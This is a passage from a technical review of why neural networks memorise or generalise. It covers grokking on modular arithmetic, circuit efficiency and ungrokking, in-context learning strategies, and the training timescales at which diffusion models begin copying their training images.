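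Because c grows with the prime, the model also predicts that γ rises from 11.6 at p = 97 to 15.4 at p = 139. At f = 0.4, memorising would then take about 4.5 times as long for the larger prime, whereas the fitted law gives the same time for both. Comparing γ prime by prime would therefore test the model better than comparing one pooled value with a range.

Batch size is a bigger problem for the basic interference model, which does not include it. In a separate analysis that accounts for unfinished runs, γ fell from 17.6 with batches of 512 examples to 7.2 when each update used the whole training set. The model's prediction is well above 7.2, so its agreement with the main experiment may partly depend on the choice of 512. Song and Ye propose that random variation between batches adds to the interference, and they fit γ = 3.98 + 319/√(batch size), but they estimated both constants from the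 data instead of deriving them from the model.

The same measurements are evidence against the rival explanation that noise in the updates helps training cross barriers in the loss. Larger batches have less noise, so this explanation predicts that γ rises with batch size, but it falls. Another rival explanation, that memorisation time depends directly on how rare memorising weights are, predicts times that are far too long.

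There is not even a candidate derivation of how generalisation time depends on size. Song and Ye analysed a simpler network that learns modular subtraction, but its generalisation time depended much more weakly on width than the transformers' did. They suggest a partial explanation for the effect of weight decay. At p = 113, T_gen fell roughly as one over the square root of the decay strength. Under certain conditions, weight decay and normalisation layers together make the weights turn at each step by an angle that grows as the square root of the decay strength. This would explain the observed dependence if the weights turned steadily towards the division rule, but if they turned in random directions, the time would fall as one over the decay strength.

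## Preference for smaller weights and simpler rules

Differences in speed can explain which solution a network reaches first, but not why a network that has already fitted its training set later drops the memorised answers. At p = 113, all of Song and Ye's networks with a width of 40 or more ended up with the division rule, including those that memorised first. Several accounts propose that training ends at the solution with smaller weights or a shorter description, which may be the rule rather than the memorised table.

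### Circuit efficiency

A network that classifies its inputs gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the right one has probability 88% if its logit is 2 higher than the other's and 99.3% if it is 5 higher. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. This loss never reaches zero, so a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower it by making its logits larger. Larger logits generally need larger weights, which weight decay opposes, and training settles where the two effects balance.

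In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that this balance favours general rules. They call any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits a *circuit*. A circuit's *efficiency* is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Suppose a network contains two circuits that both get every training example right. Training can keep the logits just as large with smaller weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the more efficient circuit is the general rule, test accuracy rises while training accuracy stays at 100%.

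On this account, a network groks if it can form both a memorising circuit and a general one, the general one is more efficient, and the general one takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that these conditions are enough. It had two fixed lookup tables, one right on every input and the other right only on the training inputs, and gradient descent learned how strongly to use each. With all the conditions in place, use of the general table began to grow only around step 2,500, and that table then replaced the memorising one. When the general table was the less efficient of the two, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent learned both at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. Learning speed therefore matters in this account too, but it only affects whether generalisation is delayed.

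### The critical dataset size

A rule can be more efficient than a memorised table because memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the rule's weights can stay the same. If we add one example to a training set, a general circuit already gets it right, so its weights don't need to change. A memorising circuit almost certainly gets it wrong and has to change, and on average the change can't make it more efficient. If more efficient weights could fit the larger set, they would also have been the better choice for the smaller one.

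Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching a certain logit size requires a squared weight norm of 100 for the rule and 0.05 per example for memorising. Memorising then requires a smaller norm for training sets of fewer than 2,000 examples, and the rule requires a smaller norm for larger sets. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the *critical dataset size*. Their argument does not determine its value, and the norm needed to memorise an example may vary.

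Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits' weights by the same factor. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that it would change the speed of grokking but not the critical dataset size. Stronger decay also leaves the network with smaller logits, so the prediction assumes that the circuit needing smaller weights is the same at every logit size.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its theory with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Some networks were trained on random labels to measure memorising on its own. Others were trained on large parts of the addition table to measure the general rule, with a check that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the wave patterns that the known rule for modular addition uses. For a given logit size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when the training set was larger, and the networks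 that used the rule did not. But the results varied a good deal between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller weight norm than the networks that used the rule.

In a second experiment, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they had learned the rule, then continued training on only a subset of it. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy collapsed, which they named *ungrokking*. (Huang and colleagues later used the word for networks that never generalise.) Accuracy fell from high to almost zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and this range was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. Other tasks gave similar results.

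Differences in learning speed don't easily explain ungrokking. The network starts with a rule that already fits every remaining example, so it can't end up memorising just because memorising is faster to learn. Networks usually forget because new examples overwrite what they have learned, but here the researchers only removed examples.

The theory also allows an intermediate outcome near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, in one case 83%, which they called semi-grokking. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory did not require it, and because some of these runs may have been unfinished, since others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

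### Does the cost have to be weight norm?

Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay, which the efficiency account does not explain. Varma and colleagues suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours small weights, much as weight decay does. Later experiments have tested the role of weight decay and the use of the weight norm to measure efficiency.

Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 of his runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. The norm fell during the delay in all 14, typically to 42% of its value at the time of memorising. The speed of the fall predicted when the network would generalise, but the size of the norm at the time of memorising did not.

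His results on the strength of weight decay fit the theory less well. With a decay of 1 or more, nearly all configurations generalised within 150,000 steps. With a decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that below a critical strength the memorising solution is stable, so that no amount of training would remove it. That seems to contradict the prediction that the strength affects only the timing. But under his fitted law, generalisation takes about 4.4 times as long at 0.1 as at 1, so some of the unsuccessful runs may just have needed more steps. Kataria's networks also had to find the rule after memorising, whereas Varma and colleagues started with networks that had already learned it. A network could get stuck at a memorising solution even if the rule needs smaller weights.

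Networks can grok without a fall in weight norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. Another was the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices that a few simple patterns can describe. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the absolute-value penalty, the network generalised even though its ordinary weight norm grew during training.

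The choice of penalty can matter even in the two-weight model from the first section, where every solution satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The smallest sum of squares is at (1, 2), but the smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 2.5). If the true rule ignores the first input, only the penalty on absolute values leads to it. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied larger linear problems where most of the true weights are zero. They found that with weight decay alone, the test error changed suddenly late in training, but the model still did not generalise.

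They also proved a timing result like the one Boursier and colleagues proved for weight decay, but for a broad class of penalties. If the learning rate and penalty are small enough and the loss has a suitable shape near the starting point, the number of steps from fitting the data to bringing the penalty close to its minimum is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). Kataria's measured times depend less strongly on both settings, with exponents of −0.50 and −0.64 instead of −1. His measurements don't directly contradict the theorem, because he used AdamW, included strong decay and measured the whole time to generalise.

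Description length is another candidate for the quantity that training keeps small. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It can't be computed in general, but compressing the object gives an upper estimate. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues used compression to estimate the complexity of networks during training in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Complexity rose as the networks memorised. With regularisation, meaning an explicit penalty, it fell again as the network generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the network never generalised.

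### A model with exact solutions

It is difficult to tell how much of a trained transformer's output comes from memorising. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) studied a model simple enough that the memorised part can be separated exactly from the rest. The model has no weight decay, so any preference for small weights comes from gradient descent itself.

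The task is to tell two classes apart. Each example has one informative number, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d numbers of random noise. As with the perceptron, we can reverse all the signs in one class, so that every example has an informative number of 1 and should get a positive score. The score is

b + S·x,

where b is the weight on the informative number, x is the list of noise numbers, S is the list of their weights, and S·x is the sum of the products. The general rule relies on b. A memorising solution uses S, choosing the weights so that each training example gets a positive score from its own noise.

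On a new example, S·x is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖S‖, where σ is the strength of the noise and ‖S‖ is the norm of the noise weights. Test accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio b/(σ‖S‖). Accuracy is 84% at a ratio of 1 and 98% at a ratio of 2, and it approaches 100% only as the ratio grows without limit.

The model uses logistic regression, in which the loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−score)). Higher scores always lower this loss, so the weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. But Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. This is called *maximum-margin bias*, because for weights of a given norm, that direction makes the lowest training score as high as possible.

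We can now compare the costs, measured as b² + ‖S‖²:

- The pure rule has b = 1 and S = 0, so it costs 1.
- The pure memorising solution has b = 0. It exists only if there is a direction along which the noise of every training example has a positive component. Let M be the largest value that the smallest of these components can take. The noise weights then need a norm of 1/M, so the solution costs 1/M².
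- A mixture that gets a share a of the required score from the rule and the rest from the noise costs a² + (1 − a)²/M². The cheapest mixture has a = 1/(1 + M²) and costs 1/(1 + M²), which is always less than 1.

If a memorising solution exists, training ends at a mixture of that solution and the rule, with b/‖S‖ equal to 1/M, rather than at the pure rule. If M is 0.2, the noise supplies only about 4% of the required score, but noise with a strength of 5 still limits test accuracy to 84%.

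Whether a memorising solution exists depends on d/N, the number of noise dimensions d per training example, where N is the number of examples. By a theorem Wendel proved in 1962, the probability that one exists equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is large, a solution almost certainly exists if d/N is above ½ and almost certainly does not if d/N is below ½. The same limit applies to a perceptron with continuous weights, which can store about two random labels per weight.

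### Slow training near the threshold

Below the threshold, the noise alone cannot fit the training set. The noise weights settle at a finite size while b keeps growing, so test accuracy approaches 100%. But just below the threshold, the noise weights become very large before they settle, because the noise can almost fit the data. When the noise is strong, they also grow quickly, and the model fits its training examples long before b is large enough to give good test accuracy.

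Because b grows with the logarithm of time, each additional unit of b takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. As d/N approaches ½ from below, the final size of the noise weights and the delay both grow without limit. In simulations with 40,000 examples and a noise strength of 5, Beck and colleagues saw a substantial delay only close to the threshold. When the informative number was itself noisy, test accuracy no longer reached 100%, but the delay remained.

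In this model, unlike in modular division, the final solution depends on whether a memorising solution is representable. But the effect is gradual. Just above the threshold, M is close to zero, so memorising requires very large weights, the mixture consists almost entirely of the rule, and test accuracy is still close to 100%. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near thresholds of this kind. Their proof covers only a linear model, and a transformer that learns its own features may behave differently.

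### Memorised tasks in in-context learning

When a network groks, the memorising solution and the general one both fit the training data, so a small difference in weight size or complexity can decide between them. In-context learning is different because memorising lowers the training loss further than the general rule does. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares memorising with the general rule in this setting.

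One of their tasks uses imaginary urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. The researchers choose a fixed set of training urns and draw each training sequence from one of them. A transformer has to predict each ball from the ones before it. The sequences are new each time, so it can memorise the list of urns rather than the sequences themselves.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%, and the first four balls include three reds. The two kinds of prediction work as follows:

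- The *memorising predictor* works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The first urn is about 11 times as likely as the second to produce this sequence, so the predictor gives the next ball an 84% chance of being red.
- The *generalising predictor* assumes that the urn could have any mix. It counts the balls, adding one to the count of each colour so that it never rules a colour out. Its prediction is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

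The memorising predictor does better on the training urns and worse on new ones. Given a long sequence from a new urn with 50% red balls, it would settle on the second training urn and keep predicting 20%.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urn problems, linear regression and classification, and compared their outputs with those of a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor. With few training tasks, the transformers soon behaved like the memorising predictor. With an intermediate number, they behaved like the generalising predictor at first and moved towards memorising later. With many tasks, they stayed close to the generalising predictor but still drifted slowly towards memorising.

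### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues describe these changes as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits and how complex it is. They treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors and calculate the odds in favour of memorising:

ln(odds) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code together with the data it needs. They fitted the remaining constants, α, β and γ, to the transformers' outputs.

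Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the simpler predictor. This is usually the generalising one, because the code for the memorising predictor has to include every training task. As N grows, the loss term catches up and memorising takes over. Adding tasks delays this by making the memorising predictor more complex, and also by reducing its advantage in loss, since a long enough list of urns includes one similar to almost any new urn. Setting the odds to 1 gives the time of the switch:

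N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The outer exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the time before the switch. In the urn experiments, the switch time grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, though the last two measured times departed from the formula. Overall, the predicted outputs matched the transformers' closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression.

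When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers that process each symbol separately, the transformers moved towards memorising and needed more training tasks before they behaved like the generalising predictor. In the formula, this corresponds to a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty on complexity. However, they fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but doesn't predict it. They also acknowledge assuming that the length of a predictor's compressed code is linked to how difficult it is to implement in a transformer.

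### Few tasks and flat directions

A preference for small weights does not always help a network generalise. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, found an exact solution for the training of a very simple attention network. Each training prompt contains examples of a different linear relationship, then a question about it. With ten-dimensional inputs, the network has 110 trainable weights.

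In suitable coordinates, each combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the curvature of the loss in that direction plus the strength of weight decay. With only ten training prompts, at least 100 of the 110 directions are flat, so moving along them does not change the prompts' errors. Training from zero therefore ends close to the smallest weights that fit the prompts, as in the model with two weights.

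With ten prompts, those smallest weights were a memorising solution. The training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 prompts, both losses fell. The general solution needs the same weights however many prompts there are. For long prompts, ten of its weights have size 10 and the rest are zero. Fitting ten prompts one by one takes smaller weights overall, as Varma and colleagues expected for training sets below a critical size.

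### What comes first and what stays

The clearest separation of speed from the final preference comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Its transformers read long sequences made up of ten different symbols, in which each symbol depends on the previous one through a table of probabilities. K is the number of different tables used in training. A network can recognise which training table produced a sequence, or it can estimate the table by checking what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. After an early stage in which it uses only how common each symbol is, training depends on K:

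| Number of tables K | Solution reached first | Solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorising | Memorising |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General rule | Memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | General rule | General rule |

Learning speed sets the lower threshold, because additional tables slow down memorising but not the learning of the general circuit. When the researchers slowed learning in one part of the general circuit by shrinking its gradients, the threshold roughly doubled, even though this doesn't change what the network computes with any given weights. When they sped up memorising by giving the network each table's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. The second result is harder to interpret, because the intervention also makes memorising a simpler task.

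Shrinking the gradients changed which solution came first, which is evidence against one part of the trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues describe. In their formula, a network generalises early because the generalising predictor is simpler. Smaller gradients do not change the complexity or loss of either predictor, so the formula could account for this change only through its fitted constants.

The upper threshold appears to reflect capacity. For K between the two thresholds, the time before memorising replaced the general rule grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², which suggests that the switch never happens above about 7,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the stored tables reduced the limit tenfold. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues instead gives a finite switching time whenever memorising lowers the loss at all. The rapid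 growth of the delay is evidence for a real limit, although 7,000 is an extrapolation and no finite experiment can rule out a very late switch.

Ungrokking is evidence that weight size affects which solution a network ends up with, just as the slowed-circuit experiment is evidence that learning speed does. In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the rule loses it when only the number of training examples is changed. Together, these experiments suggest that learning speed largely determines which solution a network reaches first, while a solution's loss and the size of the weights it needs determine whether the network keeps it.

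Experiments that vary only the amount of data cannot show whether networks fail to memorise because memorising is slower or because it needs larger weights, since adding examples increases both the time and the weights required. More data also doesn't always help when training time is fixed. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* cites parity tasks that networks learned from smaller datasets but not from a larger one in the time available.

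The effect of network size is harder to explain by a preference for smaller weights or simpler rules. Varma and colleagues' theory has no term for network size, and experiments have found opposite effects. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer examples to end up with the rule for modular addition, while in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments wider networks needed more tasks. This may be partly because extra capacity lets an in-context learner reduce its training loss by memorising, whereas a network that has learned modular addition has little loss left to reduce.

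The penalty on large weights may also play a part in Song and Ye's results, which seem to be about speed. Their network of width 52 failed to fit random labels in 30,000 epochs. It may have needed more time, or their strong weight decay may have kept the weights too small to store that many labels in so small a network. In the second case, longer training would not help, and the network would generalise immediately because weight decay prevented it from memorising. Repeating the random-label runs with weaker decay would help to tell these explanations apart.

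## Diffusion models, where memorising gives the lowest training loss

In a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, the function with the lowest possible training loss reproduces the training images, and any function that generates new ones has a higher loss. For in-context learning, too, memorising fits the training data better than generalising does, but this isn't true for modular division.

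Diffusion models trained on large datasets nevertheless generate mostly new images. An implicit bias in the strict sense cannot explain this, because solutions that memorise have a lower training loss than solutions that generalise. The network may instead be too small to memorise its training images, or training may stop before it memorises them.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. At each training step, the algorithm takes a training image x and mixes it with random noise z, one number per pixel:

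u = αx + σz

A larger σ means more noise, and α shrinks the image as the noise grows. The network estimates x from u and the noise level, and the loss is the average squared error of this estimate. Many networks estimate the noise instead, which is equivalent except that the loss weights the noise levels differently. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's estimate at every step.

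Several original images could have produced the same noisy one, so the estimate with the smallest average error is a weighted average of the possible originals. In the training loss, the only possible originals are the n training images. The exact optimum is therefore

estimate(u) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖u − αxᵢ‖²/2σ²) and the weights add up to 1.

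Suppose there are two training images of a single pixel, with values −1 and 1, and take α = 1. If the noisy value is 0.5 and σ = 1, the weights on the two images are 27% and 73%, and the estimate is 0.46. If σ = 0.3, the second image gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. Generation finishes at very low noise, so every generated pixel ends up at −1 or 1, even if real images can have any value in between.

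This is the only function that attains the lowest loss, as Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. A larger network therefore cannot reach that loss with any other function. The best function for the true distribution of images has a higher training loss, and *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on the difference for data in well-separated clusters. The difference does not vanish even if the number of training examples grows as a power of the number of pixels.

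According to *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2025 that the random noise in the training targets does not drive generalisation, and concluded that models generalise when the network fails to fit the optimum. This suggests that the noise is not what keeps networks away from the optimum, but it leaves the actual cause unexplained.

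### New images first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed networks through very long training runs. They used greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, 32 by 32 pixels in size, with between 128 and 32,768 training images. The networks were U-Nets, which process an image at several resolutions, trained by SGD with momentum. At 40 points during training, the researchers generated 10,000 images and measured two things:

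- **Quality**, by a standard score that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.
- **Copying**, as the share of generated images that are less than a third as far from their nearest training image as from the second nearest.

In a network with 4 million weights, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. With 1,024 training images, the network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million.

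Training selects a generalising solution first and moves towards the memorising one later, if it continues for long enough, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Stopping in between gives new images of good quality. For this network, the time when it learns to generate good new images and the time when it starts copying would coincide at about 330 training images. With fewer images, it should start copying first.

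Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, giving it from 1 million to 16 million weights. Doubling the width halved both the time to reach good quality and the time to start copying, so the training-set size at which the two times coincide stayed about the same. In Song and Ye's transformers, by contrast, memorising sped up much more than learning to divide.

Three widths are too few to establish a general rule, and *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a different pattern. Its wider networks took slightly longer to produce valid new samples but started copying training examples much earlier, so the period between the two shrank. A network of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000.

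### Is it just repetition?

The proportional law still held when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on 128 to 512 images and used the whole training set at every step. Each image then appeared exactly once per step, but the number of steps before copying grew in proportion to the number of images, so the law cannot be explained by a network memorising an image after seeing it a fixed number of times. With a fixed batch size, that explanation could account for the law, because each image in a larger training set appears less often.

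Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, likewise found that copying began after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set. But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps, at least for batches of 16 to 128 images. The repetition account predicts this for a training set of fixed size. The experiments used different networks, images and optimisers, so it is unclear which difference matters. In all three papers, the time before memorising grows in proportion to the size of the training set when the batch size is fixed.

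### Room to memorise and time to memorise

A network also needs enough weights to represent the memorising function. Bonnaire and colleagues write n*(p) for the largest training set that a network with p weights can memorise, however long it trains. The architecture prevents it from memorising a larger set. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* supports the existence of such a limit by proving that the network size needed to represent the memorising function grows with the number of training images, while a compact network can represent the true function.

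Below n*(p), whether a network copies depends on when training stops. Bonnaire and colleagues mapped this boundary by looking for the smallest training set that produced no copies at the point where quality levels off, and at three and eight times that point. For the network with 4 million weights, the law of 300 steps per image would put the boundary at about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 images, respectively. The researchers expect the boundary to keep rising with training time until it reaches n*(p), but they did not train the U-Nets long enough to find that limit.

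The two boundaries are easy to confuse in an experiment with a fixed training time. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that larger U-Nets needed more training images before they switched from memorising to generalising, both on CIFAR-10 and on church photographs. It attributes this to the larger networks' greater capacity. But the same result could occur if larger networks memorise faster, because they would then memorise more images in the time available.

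### Why memorising takes longer

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times in a *random-feature model*, a network with one hidden layer whose units compute fixed random combinations of the inputs. Training changes only the output weights. Each data point is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and a separate model is trained for each noise level.

The output is linear in the trained weights, so the weights approach their final values exponentially along independent directions, as in Bai and Huang's attention network. The rate in each direction is proportional to a number called its eigenvalue, so a direction with an eigenvalue one hundredth as large takes a hundred times as long.

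With d = 100 input numbers, p = 6,400 hidden units and n = 3,200 examples, the directions fall into three groups:

- In 100 directions, one per input number, the eigenvalues are large and do not depend on the number of examples. Learning these directions lowers the training loss and the test loss together.
- In 3,200 directions, one per training example, the eigenvalues are much smaller. Learning these lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.
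- The other 3,100 directions affect neither loss.

In suitable units, the time for a direction is p/d divided by its eigenvalue. The large eigenvalues are of order p/d, so the generalising part takes a constant time. The smallest eigenvalue in the slow group is

s² + v²(√(p/n) − 1)²,

where s and v depend on the noise level and the type of hidden unit. If p is much larger than n, this is roughly v²p/n. The p then cancels, and memorising takes a time proportional to n/d, in line with the law for the U-Nets.

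In this model, n*(p) equals p, so a network with 6,400 hidden units cannot memorise more than 6,400 examples. But p cancels from both times, so the model does not reproduce the faster training of wider U-Nets.

Favero and colleagues give a more general argument, which also explains why the slow directions are slow. At low noise, the noisy versions of one training image lie close to that image and far from all the others. A correction that pulls them towards the image affects only 1/n of the training loss. The gradient for this correction is therefore proportional to 1/n, and learning it takes time proportional to n. All the images contribute to the gradient for features they share, so the time to learn those features does not grow with n.

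The derivation is for kernel regression, which behaves like a very wide network whose hidden features hardly change during training. The time to memorise is at least proportional to n/σ^ν, where ν is 1 for one standard kind of ReLU network and 2 for random features. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer, the time followed this formula even when the features could change.

### The same law in larger models

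Favero and colleagues found the proportional law in a much wider range of models. One was a U-Net with about 500 million weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set as the training and test losses began to separate, the network produced good images and no copies. A text model with 165 million weights behaved the same way, as did a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that they trained further on a small set of images.

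Another of their experiments shows more directly that the early solution is general. They trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and generated images from both using the same random noise. Before memorising began, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Afterwards, their outputs diverged, and each network's images became more like its own training set. If the networks had been storing their own training images from the start, their early outputs would not have matched so closely.

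The early solution can still be incomplete. Favero and colleagues also trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, which let them check whether each generated string was valid. For a grammar with three levels, a network should in theory need about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules. Networks trained on 256 or 1,024 examples produced valid strings only once they had begun to copy their training examples. With 16,384 examples, the network produced valid new strings well before it copied any.

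The network needs about 10,000 examples to learn a grammar with five levels. Given 1,024, it learned the lower levels, which govern short stretches of the string, but never the deepest ones. Two networks trained on separate sets again learned nearly the same function before memorising, although neither had learned the whole grammar. The function a network learns before memorising thus depends little on which examples it was trained on, even when that function is only partly right.

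### Overfitting without copying

In the random-feature model, memorising means that the test loss rises while the training loss falls. This need not mean that the model generates copies. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that the two can happen at very different times. They studied kernel regression with about as many training images as pixels, d. Their model can represent the memorising optimum exactly or as closely as one likes, so it does not lack room. Gradient descent goes through three stages:

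1. After a time proportional to d, the model has learned how the pixels vary together, and its test loss is lowest.
2. After a time that grows as a higher power of d, the training loss is close to zero. The model achieves this with narrow corrections around each training image. Elsewhere, it has forgotten how the pixels vary together, and its estimates are poor.
3. Only after a time that grows faster than any power of d does the model reach the memorising optimum and generate copies.

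Early in the second stage, the model does not copy training images, because the path from noise to a finished image almost never passes close enough to one for the narrow corrections to take effect. The images it generates are not good either.

The U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues also overfitted before they copied, but the delay between the two was far shorter. The time to overfit and the time to copy both grew in proportion to n. The kernel model is too simple to describe these U-Nets fully, because it can learn at most the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together.

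It also treats every noise level separately, whereas practical models use one network for all of them. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined an extreme case where the network must use the same function at every noise level. This constraint raised the training loss but lowered the loss on the true distribution. Sharing a network across noise levels may therefore be another reason diffusion models miss the memorising optimum.

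### A model too small to store everything

Training time matters when a network has plenty of capacity to memorise. Buchanan and colleagues studied models with too little capacity to do so, using data from K round clusters in d dimensions. Their model removes noise using a formula that assumes the data come from M clusters. Training adjusts the M cluster centres and one shared variance, which sets how widely the clusters spread.

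If M = K, the model can represent the true distribution. If M equals the number of training samples, N, the model can put one centre on each sample and set the variance to zero, which gives the memorising optimum. Larger models can represent both solutions. When M is between K and N, the model can also store M of the samples and ignore the rest. It then generates only copies, even though it has not memorised the whole training set.

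The researchers compared this partially memorising solution with the true distribution by their training losses. Let s be the variance of each coordinate within a cluster and ψ = α²/σ² the ratio of signal to noise. At low to moderate noise, the full memorising optimum recognises each sample and makes almost no error. The other two solutions do worse:

- A model of the true distribution can tell which cluster a noisy sample belongs to, but it has to estimate the sample's position within the cluster. Its average squared error is s/(1 + ψs) per coordinate, or ds/(1 + ψs) in total.
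- The partially memorising model makes almost no error on the M samples it has stored. For each of the others, it returns stored samples from the same cluster. The squared distance between two samples from a cluster is 2ds on average, and averaging several stored samples can reduce the error to nearly ds. Over the whole training set, the error is C(1 − M/N)ds, with C between 1 and 2.

Storing more samples reduces the second error but not the first. The two are equal at

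M* = N × [1 − 1/(C(1 + ψs))].

With N = 200, s = 1, C = 2 and ψ = 1.5, the crossover is at M* = 160. With less noise (ψ = 9), it is at M* = 190. The training loss combines many noise levels, so the overall crossover depends on how they are weighted, but for any fixed weights it should be roughly proportional to N.

Buchanan and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. With N = 200 training samples in d = 50 dimensions and K = 12 clusters, small models generated new samples and large ones generated copies of training samples, with a rapid change in between. They repeated this for 64 combinations of N, d and K, and recorded the smallest model for which at least half of the generated samples were copies. This size was always close to 0.8N, or about 160 for N = 200.

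### What the crossover explains

The proportionality to N supports the idea that training follows whichever solution has the lower loss. The factor of 0.8 is weaker evidence, because Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights on the noise levels to match the observed switches. With these weights, the crossover predicted the switch to within one or two components on average, including in settings they had not used in the fit. But the switches in those settings were also near 0.8N, so a single constant would have predicted them about as well.

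The fitted weights also differ from those used in training, which weighted each noise level by ψ and so put nearly all the weight on the lowest noise. With the training weights, the formula gives a crossover above 0.99N, so models with M between 0.8N and 0.99N should have generalised, but they copied instead. One possible reason is that the trained models matched neither of the two idealised solutions. Their variance fell steadily as M grew, even among models that still generalised, and did not reach zero before the switch was complete.

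Gradient descent often failed from random weights, so the researchers placed each initial centre on a training sample and set the variance close to zero. Training therefore began at a partially memorising solution. Models well below the switch still moved away from it and ended close to the true distribution. Because they started at such a solution, a lack of time or ability to find one cannot explain why they didn't memorise.

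The order here is the reverse of that in modular division, where Song and Ye's networks had enough estimated capacity for the whole training set well before they began to memorise first. In the diffusion model, training selects copying at M = 160, when the model can memorise only part of the training set. It cannot store all 200 samples until M = 200.

This is possible because a generator can copy without having stored every training sample. A lookup table with 80% of the answers still gets most of the remaining training problems wrong, whereas a generator that has stored 80% of its training samples can produce copies every time. Much smaller models, down to a single component, can represent a solution that stores only some of the samples. Between one and 160 components, training could use such a solution but selects one that generalises.

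A version with coloured images of clothing switched similarly, but these images still came from a simple mixture of clusters. Nobody knows how many of a U-Net's weights correspond to one stored image, so the factor of 0.8 does not apply to U-Nets.

### How much is settled?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models do not memorise. The training time needed to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and practical training stops long before that point. At 300 steps per image, a million images would take 300 million steps, although the number of steps per image depends on the network and the optimiser. In their view, the more important question is what a network learns before it starts to memorise.

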